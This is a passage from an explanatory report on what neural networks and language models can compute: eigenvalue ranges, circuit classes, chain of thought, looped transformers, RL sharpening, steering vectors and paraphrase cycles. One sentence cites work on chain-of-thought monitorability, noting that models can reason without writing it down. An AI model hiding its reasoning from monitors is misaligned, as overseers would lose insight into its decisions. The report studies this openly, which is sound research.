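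They then extended the range to run from −1 to 1. In Mamba, this means replacing each factor s with 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet it means doubling one coefficient. They trained both versions of each model on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs:

| Model and eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
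|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Another of their theorems helps explain why Mamba improved less on arithmetic. Counting in threes requires a state that rotates through three positions. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a real factor, which can only keep the number the same, shrink it or change its sign. DeltaNet's matrices can reflect the state, and two reflections in a row make a rotation.

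A reflection can also swap two cups. When each rearrangement was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range learned the permutation problem fully, while a five-layer version with the original range generalised only slightly beyond the training length of 32. With arbitrary rearrangements of five items, which can require four swaps, no model got whole sequences right even at length 30. Grazzi and colleagues then spread each rearrangement over four input symbols, which gave the network four updates to carry it out. With this change, the five-layer DeltaNet with the extended range worked well up to about 200 symbols, or 50 rearrangements.

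Larger models remained stable with the extended range. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the modified version performed comparably on general language tasks and predicted code and mathematical text better. Both versions have the same connections and number of parameters, but they were trained separately, and the permitted range is part of how a unit works, so the experiments compare two closely related architectures. Even so, they show how little one can infer about the problems a model can solve from a label such as "linear recurrent network".

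### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer without written reasoning has no recurrence. It passes each token of the input, roughly a word or part of a word, through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before, however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if a fixed-depth transformer's precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n, every problem it can solve is in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Parity is in TC⁰. The permutation problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log n. If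 TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most theorists believe that it doesn't, in which case no such transformer can solve the permutation problem at every input length.

With a fixed number of bits of precision, the limit is stricter and doesn't depend on a conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if such a transformer rounds after every addition, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. Earlier work proved that AC⁰ excludes parity, so whether the limit rules out parity depends on the transformer's precision.

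These limits apply when inputs can be arbitrarily long, but a deep transformer can still handle quite long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to solve any regular problem on inputs up to length n. By that formula, 32 layers can handle 64 rearrangements and 80 layers can handle 262,144.

### Writing down intermediate steps

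A chain of thought removes the limit on depth by turning the model's output into input. To track the cups, the model can write the new order after each rearrangement. Each step then depends only on the last order it wrote and the next rearrangement, so a few layers are enough. The number of steps it may write determines what it can solve:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
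|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | None outside TC⁰, or outside AC⁰ at fixed precision |
| Proportional to n | Every regular problem, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive level of the Chomsky hierarchy |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps come from Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed how a transformer can simulate one Turing machine step with each step it writes. They assumed precision grows with the logarithm of the total length and that each attention head, the part of a layer that selects earlier tokens, averages equally over the best matches. Their construction also requires that a position can't attend to itself and that a layer can normalise a selected part of its input. Qiu and colleagues' theorem covers an unlimited number of steps.

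Li and colleagues reached a similar result with fixed precision. They proved that T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, because each step can compute one gate and write down its value. Their proof requires the number of values representing each token to grow with log n, and it allows the weights to differ for each input length.

A logarithmic number of steps does not enlarge the class of solvable problems, because the model can produce too few different texts in that many steps. For an input of length 1,024, it would take about ten steps. If it chooses between two symbols at each step, it can produce only 1,024 texts, and a circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

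The model must also generate the extra tokens itself. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that instead receive a polynomial number of blank tokens. These models can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The blanks allow more parallel work, but they don't feed any layer's result back to the first layer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this kind of result depends little on the type of attention or the model's width, though fixed precision again lowers the class to AC⁰.

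Li and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on the permutation problem. Models with a chain of thought solved the task, while those without one mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. The improvement could have come from the extra training information in the intermediate orders, so the researchers trained other models to predict those orders without reading them back. These models did much worse, especially when they had few layers. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from feeding the steps back. To test chain of thought, the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps and checked whether the model predicted every next one, which is slightly stricter than checking only the final answer.

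The experiment trained separate weights for each condition, but the theory allows a comparison with the weights held fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof constructs a transformer for the permutation problem that can track the cups for any n if it writes n steps. If it writes only log n steps, neither it nor any other transformer of fixed depth can do so for every n, assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

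### Running the same layers again

A model can also gain depth without generating tokens if it passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times, as looped or recurrent-depth transformers do. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one set of weights can solve a regular problem at every input length n if the block runs about log₂ n times.

For the cups, each loop can combine the rearrangements in pairs. The first loop reduces 1,024 rearrangements to 512, the second leaves 256, and after ten loops only the overall rearrangement remains. The same approach works for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a route exists between two points in a network. Each loop doubles the length of the routes the model has checked.

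Ten loops can do what ten written steps probably can't, because each loop updates all positions at once while a written step adds a single token. More loops extend the class of solvable problems further. With blank tokens available, (log n)^d loops on an input of length n solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows as (log n)^d. Over all values of d, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Theorists conjecture that NC is smaller than P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of written steps is probably more powerful than (log n)^d loops. But *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a proof that loops can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of steps, so loops are at least as powerful as deterministic chain of thought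 when both run for the same number of iterations.

Training can find solutions that scale in this way. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five items. They recorded the greatest length at which the best model of each depth reached 95% accuracy. The layers needed for length n closely followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

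Doubling the length thus required about five more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more items. These models did not repeat layers, so the experiment supports the predicted need for depth but does not show that looped models learn the same solution.

### Do looped models settle?

The report's dynamical concepts apply directly to looped transformer language models. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a typical design, in which initial layers read the input, a core block runs repeatedly, and final layers produce the output. The core starts from random noise and receives the processed input again on every loop. It is therefore a dynamical system with constant input and can have fixed points, cycles or chaos.

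*Solve the Loop* (2026) gives a bound for the simplest case, in which each loop multiplies the distance to a fixed point by at most L, where L is below 1. After T loops, the distance is at most L^T times its starting value. At L = 0.5, 20 loops reduce it by a factor of at least a million. The bound holds only near the fixed point and under an assumption that a trained transformer may not meet.

Fast settling would also limit what more loops can achieve. If L were 0.5 for inputs of every length, a model with fixed precision would settle after roughly the same number of loops on short and long inputs, so it would be no more powerful than a transformer of fixed depth. To solve ever longer permutation problems, the model must take more loops to settle as inputs get longer.

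*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) found a related pattern in small models built for reasoning tasks. The researchers aligned the runs by the step at which the model first solved each problem, and found that its internal state moved much less after that step, while on unsolved problems it kept moving. Some small disturbances to the settled states would still have grown, so these states were not stable in every direction.

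Large looped models differ in whether their states settle as they loop. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, improves on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that Huginn's states approach fixed points but those of another model, Ouro, do not. The same study shows that a looped model can save memory by storing information about earlier tokens only from the final loop, but this is safe only if the state has nearly stopped changing. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops and no pressure to settle, storing only the final loop cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models with suitable fixed points stayed within 0.4 points of their usual average across a range of tests.

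Other looped models follow cycles, wider orbits or slow drifts. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews these findings, including evidence that models with the same architecture, training objective and performance can end up in different dynamical phases. It remains unclear whether the continuing motion contributes to the computation or is just fading slowly. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) proposes distinguishing these patterns by freezing the parameters and input and continuing the loop. The method checks whether the full state returns to an earlier value and, if not, tests for chaos. It checks separately whether the answer is correct, since a model can settle on a wrong one.

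Training can change whether a looped model's state settles or drifts. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), removing a single training term, which rewarded the model for ending at a fixed point, made the state drift instead of settle, even though the architecture was unchanged. Models whose states settled could run for extra loops without harm, and on some tasks the extra loops helped. Models that drifted or barely settled lacked at least one of these properties.

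Accuracy often peaks after only a few loops. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) compared spoken-dialogue models trained with different numbers of loops and found that the one trained with four reasoned best overall. A model trained with six was less accurate, partly because it followed the required answer format less well. Some inputs also need fewer loops than others. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adjust its number of loops to the input and gave it access to its states from earlier loops. It scored 56.9% on mathematics questions with an average of 2.0 loops, 2.2 percentage points above the best score with a fixed number of loops. These benchmarks don't vary problem length systematically, so we can't tell from a gain or loss in accuracy whether the class of solvable problems has changed.

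### Which limits are proved?

Several results in this section need no unproved assumption, including the limits that noise places on recurrent networks, the theorem on eigenvalues and parity, and the failure of fixed-precision transformers on parity. But the claim that transformers with growing precision can't solve the permutation problem depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. The corresponding claims for graph connectivity and problems that need polynomially many written steps depend on similar conjectures.

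As of August 2026, these separations were still conjectures. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC⁰. In the same month, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* that certain threshold circuits with two layers of gates need nearly n³ wires to do appreciably better than chance on a problem from a class much larger than NC¹. That is still far from separating TC⁰ from NC¹, which would require ruling out circuits of every fixed depth and every polynomial size for a problem as simple as the cups.

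If the two classes were equal, the exact result for blank tokens implies that some fixed-depth transformer could track the cups at every length. Few theorists expect the classes to be equal.

### What training finds

A proof that no suitable weights exist also rules out finding them by training, but a proof that they do exist is much less informative about trained models. Weiss and colleagues think training is unlikely to find the carefully arranged weights used in the Turing-machine constructions.

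Parity shows how wide the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. Parity is in TC⁰, so a transformer with growing precision and some blank tokens can solve it at every length. Li and colleagues found that even a one-layer model solved it when trained and tested at the same length. But when Grazzi and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 40 bits and tested it on longer ones, it scored 0.022, close to chance.

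The training data can determine which kind of solution a network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that transformers can learn a general method for graph connectivity only from suitable examples. Tests on longer problems can show whether a trained model has such a method only if the evaluator gives the model enough loops or written steps to solve them.

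## Language models: what changes when the weights do not

Training fixes a language model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can still change its behaviour with a prompt, a written chain of thought, a sampling setting or a vector added to its internal activations.

To write text, the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i and picks that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

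Here T is the temperature, a sampling setting. If only two tokens have a realistic chance and their scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. In the limit as T approaches 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

A language model carries an internal state h from layer to layer, and an experimenter can add a steering vector s to h after a chosen layer. If s is constant, it is a set of biases, much like the task cues in the networks of Driscoll and colleagues.

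| What the user changes | What this does | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Gives the model a different input | Fully fixed |
| The length of the written chain of thought | Adds steps and feeds the model's own text back as input | Fully fixed |
| The temperature | Makes the choice among scored tokens more or less random | Fully fixed |
| A constant vector added to a layer | Changes that layer's biases | Weights-fixed |

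Temperature is a borderline case. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as setting the gain of the output layer to 1/T, but the division happens after the network has finished its computation.

Only chain of thought has been proven able to enlarge the class of problems a model can solve. Models can also reason without writing anything down, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

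Test conditions affect scores even for the strongest current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A gap like this could arise because the model computes differently in the two setups, but it could also have a more ordinary cause.

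### What repeated tries can explain

The dullest cause is that the model got more chances. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of its tries. The probability that it succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

A new prompt or a longer chain of thought doesn't change a model's weights. If it raises success from 5% to 92% but uses as much compute as 50 ordinary tries, repetition would have done as well. If it uses only as much compute as five tries, repetition would have given 23%, and the improvement needs another explanation.

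The comparison assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the 50. It also has to be made separately for each problem, because applying the formula to an average success rate gives an upper limit on what repetition can achieve. For example, a model that averages 5% might solve half the problems in 10% of tries and never solve the other half, so 50 tries would solve only about half of all the problems.

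Establishing a change of regime requires at least one of the four signs: an abrupt change in activity, dependence on history, a different internal mechanism or a different class of solvable problems. Beating repetition does not establish one either.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Because this changes the weights, comparing the model before and after holds only the architecture fixed. But if training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model (the model before this training) could already produce them without any change to its weights.

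In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 tries at each problem in Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

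The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of tries. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The lack of variety in the trained models' answers doesn't fully explain it either, because raising the temperature until the answers were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly. There is less evidence that the base model can already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. The base model assigned them high probability, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

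*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from applying a standard reinforcement-learning method to a 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the training raised first-try accuracy from 64.5% to 77.5%. The base model solved 76.2% in two tries and 83.8% in four. On the harder OlympiadBench, the training raised first-try accuracy from 28.5% to 39.6%, and the base model solved 38.5% in two tries. The training therefore helped about as much as one extra try for a user who can check answers, and it helps a user who can't check them much more.

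Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that a fall in pass@k does not show that the model learned nothing new. During training, the model typically gets eight tries at each problem. If it succeeds once, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row would be

(7/8)^256 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−15

Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can stop it from solving other problems. Extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average first-try accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

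They also followed problems the base model had failed in all 256 tries. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance alone would produce some of the gains. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 23% chance of solving it in another 256 tries. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise separately, and the test of their intervention doesn't depend on selecting such problems. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

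A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested. The gains were 0.4, 0 and 0.2 percentage points on three of them and 10 points on the AIME 2025 math competition, where the model solved 19 of the 30 problems instead of 16. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that it widens that range.

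*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines training as *sharpening* a model if it improves pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, and as *expanding* it if it improves both. In that study, reinforcement learning sharpened models that had already trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it improved both pass@1 and pass@32. But in some of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model overtook the reinforcement-trained model only after hundreds of tries, so 32 may be too few to show whether reinforcement learning expanded the model.

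By this definition, some of the latest evidence points against the conclusions drawn from it. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. First-try accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share solved in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems. But the share it couldn't solve in 256 tries fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which looks like a modest expansion. Their stronger evidence is that simple classifiers that detected reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity worked about equally well at every checkpoint.

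*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, which gained 2.1 points on the first try while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages are consistent with solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may come from a single problem.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Training sharpens existing behaviour where the model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why, arguing that reinforcement learning combines steps the model can already do into new abilities. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises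 the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in 12% of tries, without having learned any new step.

This removes much of the disagreement. The formula for p_i gives every token some chance, so a base model could in principle write any text unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. The question of whether it "already had" an ability therefore has a useful answer only for a stated number of tries. At a few hundred tries, most of the gain in these experiments was sharpening, with some expansion that depended on the training method. The models were far weaker than today's strongest ones. None of the experiments showed a jump at a critical setting or tested ever longer problems, so the claim that reinforcement learning moves a model into a new regime would be only an analogy.

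### Steering a base model towards reasoning

If training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, we should be able to reach them without changing the weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), using nine pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to reason at length before answering.

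They used a small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activity using a few recurring patterns, to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's next token. They added this vector to the base model's activity a little over a third of the way through its layers.

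The two models then ran together. Where they agreed on the next token, the system wrote it. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add, a small trained network set its strength, and the base model chose the token. On MATH-500, this hybrid closed the following share of the gap between the two models:

| Training of the thinking model | Parameters | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap closed |
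|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

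Distillation trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Across three benchmarks, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four pairs with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but the individual results average to 11% only if the model with mixed training is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

The contrast is large and fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k above the base model's throughout. It supports the view that distillation teaches something the base model lacked, although better vectors might have closed more of the gap. The title is too strong for the larger models, because on the two harder benchmarks the hybrids closed only about half of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter pairs with reinforcement learning.

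The hybrid's base model also has help from a thinking model, which reads every word and decides when to intervene. Those interventions could carry enough information to dictate a correct answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors can't when applied to only 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. A choice among ten vectors can convey 3.3 bits. If the system steers 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution, the thinking model makes 60 such choices and can convey about 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only 10.

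The controls show that the choice of categories and vectors matters. In two of the pairs, the full system closed about 77% of the gap, while choosing categories at random closed 20% to 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering. These controls don't separate the base model's own reasoning from guidance by a model that may have already solved the problem. The researchers also didn't compare the hybrid, which runs two models, with repeated tries by the base model with the same amount of compute.

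The steering therefore doesn't clearly show any of the four signs. The paper's explanation is that the base model's mechanisms stay the same and the thinking model determines when they are used. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found similar control in distilled models, where adding or subtracting a vector changed how readily the model backtracked or expressed uncertainty. This is closer to adjusting a tendency than to crossing a bifurcation.

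### Training only the added vectors

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, removed the second model. They added one constant vector after every layer, froze all the original weights and trained only the vectors by reinforcement learning. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, this means training 131,072 numbers, or one for about every 60,000 weights. They compared the results with training all the weights, using two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). These are the accuracies when they trained and tested on the same set:

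| Model | GSM8K: untrained | Vectors only | All weights | MATH: untrained | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

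They also trained on each set and tested on the other, which makes 16 comparisons in all. The vectors did better than full training in five, tied in one and did worse in ten, averaging 1.5 percentage points below it. LoRA, which trains small adjustments to the weight matrices, averaged 0.7 points above full training. It was still 3.1 points short of full training for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, although Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always bridges the gap the vectors leave.

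Some of these gains are far too large for repeated tries to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B began with an average success rate of 0.63% on GSM8K. At that rate, fifty tries per problem would solve at most 27% of the problems, and matching the steered model's 73.8% would take at least 212 tries per problem.

A simpler explanation than a new regime is that the untrained models weren't putting their final answers inside the formatting command that the checker looked for. Using a different prompt and a language model as grader, Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9% for the same untrained Qwen model on GSM8K and 32.3% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 MATH problems. The Llama score is higher than the 27.4% that Sinii and colleagues obtained after training all the model's weights. The two studies differ in several ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent gain in reasoning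 probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. The resampling test can rule out repetition as the explanation for a gain without ruling out others, such as formatting.

Sinii and colleagues take their results as support for the view that the base model already had the reasoning skills. Their working assumption is that a vector can only amplify what is there. That assumption isn't safe in general, because Williams and colleagues built classifiers out of random weights by training only biases. Sinii and colleagues' experiment does show that a very small change can produce most of the benefit of full training on these tests.

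It leaves open whether the change is gradual. An experimenter could test this by multiplying the trained vectors by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 in small steps and recording the model's internal activity at each step. A sudden jump in that activity would be the first sign of a new regime, while a steady drift would mean that the vectors had only adjusted the old one.

### Context that rearranges internal representations

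A prompt can change a model's internal activity more thoroughly than one might expect of an input. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model had to continue the walk without a description of the grid.

The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each word over the 50 most recent words of the context. To measure how well this activity matched the grid, they added up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. For example, if apple, car and bird stand in a row and the model represents them by the numbers 0, 5 and 1, the total is 25 + 16 = 41. If the numbers change to 0, 1 and 2, the total falls to 2. (Giving every word the same number would make the total zero, but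 the words' representations stayed distinct.)

As the context grew, the total fell, and a plot of the two main directions of variation came to look like the grid. Shortly after the total reached its minimum, the model's accuracy at choosing a valid neighbour began to rise quickly. The weights stayed the same throughout.

Is it an abrupt change? Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and Park and colleagues located the turning point by fitting two straight lines against the logarithm of context length. Such a fit will find a turning point even in a smooth curve. They also found that the turning point moved to longer contexts as the grid grew, following a power law, but simple copying would do something similar. If a model only had to see a word once to know its neighbours, the probability that it had seen a given one of n words in a context of length l would be

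1 − (1 − 1/n)^l ≈ 1 − e^(−l/n)

This depends only on l/n, so every point on the curve would shift in proportion to the number of words. The better evidence against copying is that the model's accuracy matched neither this curve nor one that required two sightings. The researchers compare the turning point to percolation, in which randomly added links suddenly connect most of a network, but they call the analogy loose because their graphs were small.

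The evidence for a changed mechanism is also mixed. A preliminary experiment found that altering activity along the main directions affected the model's predictions, so the model seems to make some use of the map. But when the words were days of the week, arranged in a scrambled ring, the usual weekly order still dominated the representations. The new ring appeared only in weaker directions, although the model learned to follow the new order.

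*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the reorganisation and found that models often can't use the new representations flexibly. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure formed early and later degraded. Finding such a structure in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model can do everything the structure would allow.

Dependence on history, another of the four signs, means little in this experiment because a transformer receives its whole history as current input, so two different histories are two different inputs.

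### Competing algorithms

In a much smaller model, researchers can specify which algorithms the context might select. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. The number of different chains in the training data ranged from 4 to 2,048.

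A model can predict the next symbol in a sequence by counting single symbols or pairs. After ABABABA, single counts slightly favour A, while pair counts favour B. The model can use either kind of count to work out the Markov chain that generated the sequence from the context alone, or to look for the best match among the chains it memorised in training. Of the four resulting algorithms, only the two that rely on the context alone generalise well to new chains.

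A weighted mixture of the four methods matched the trained models' predictions almost perfectly. Which method dominated depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the context. With 64 chains, the model began to rely on pair counts from the context, but after about 1,000 training steps it gradually went back to relying on memorised chains and became worse at new ones. Of the three factors, only context length can change without changing the weights.

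Context can sharply change a model's behaviour even when the underlying procedure stays the same. Suppose a model is choosing between two memorised chains, starting from even odds, and each new symbol is twice as likely under the first. The odds double with every symbol and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten, so the model's predictions switch quickly through repeated use of the same rule.

An algorithm can match a model's predictions even if the model computes them differently. Park, Lubana and colleagues offer some internal evidence of the mechanism. They could reconstruct the training chains from the model's neurons when it relied on memorised chains, but not when it relied on pair counts from the context. However, they compared models at different stages of training, with different weights. They use "phase" to mean a range of conditions in which one algorithm describes the output best. A phase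 in this sense need not involve an attractor or a bifurcation, so its resemblance to a dynamical regime is an analogy.

### Rewriting in circles

The analogy becomes literal when a model repeatedly processes its own output. If P is the operation of paraphrasing a text, repeating it gives

T_{n+1} = P(T_n)

With greedy decoding, P always turns the same text into the same result. Applying P repeatedly is therefore a dynamical system whose state is the text, and it can have fixed points and cycles.

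Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions. The researchers scored how similar each text was to the one two steps earlier, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama3-70B 0.60. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone can't establish a cycle, but comparisons between all 15 versions showed the alternation clearly. These models are old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

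A fixed rule acting on a limited number of texts must eventually repeat one, but the speed of the repetition needs explaining. If a rule assigned each of a million possible paraphrases a random successor, a chain would run for about 1,250 steps on average before repeating.

The task explains part of the pattern. A paraphrase must differ from its source, so a fixed point is impossible and a two-step cycle is the simplest alternative. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the version before its source and required the new text to differ from both, a three-step cycle appeared. This is the closest to a bifurcation of the language-model results here, because changing the instructions replaced one kind of attractor with another while the weights stayed fixed.

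The two-step cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. Prompting for more variety lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered it only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

With random sampling, the term "attractor" is again approximate, because the text can leave any cycle by chance. Longer texts also have more ways to vary. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote 450 paragraphs 50 times each. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred exactly, although individual sentences often did.

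These patterns depend on both the model and how it is run. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier findings that the prompt and the design of the loop can determine whether the text converges, oscillates or keeps exploring. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reduced the state to two tokens, ran each model greedily from 96 random starts and classified the models by where the runs ended up. According to the paper, the resulting classes don't carry over to ordinary prompts.

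Such cycles can affect whether a model's work is correct. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in programs, using greedy decoding. Some runs reached a program that no longer changed, while others entered cycles, which were longer when the model could fix only one bug at a time. In some two-step cycles, one version of the program was correct and the other wasn't, so whether the final program worked depended on whether the loop stopped after an odd or even number of rounds.

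## Predicting what a deployed model can do

When a model's repairs alternate between a working program and a faulty one, whether it can fix the program depends on the number of rounds. Other abilities also depend on the conditions of use, including the prompt, the tools, what information is available from earlier steps, the output token limit, the sampling settings and the number of attempts.

Let s(θ, c) be the probability that a model with weights θ succeeds at a task under conditions c, where c covers everything on that list. A test measures s under one set of conditions. Two other quantities often matter more:

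reach = the largest s(θ, c) under any conditions that users could bring about

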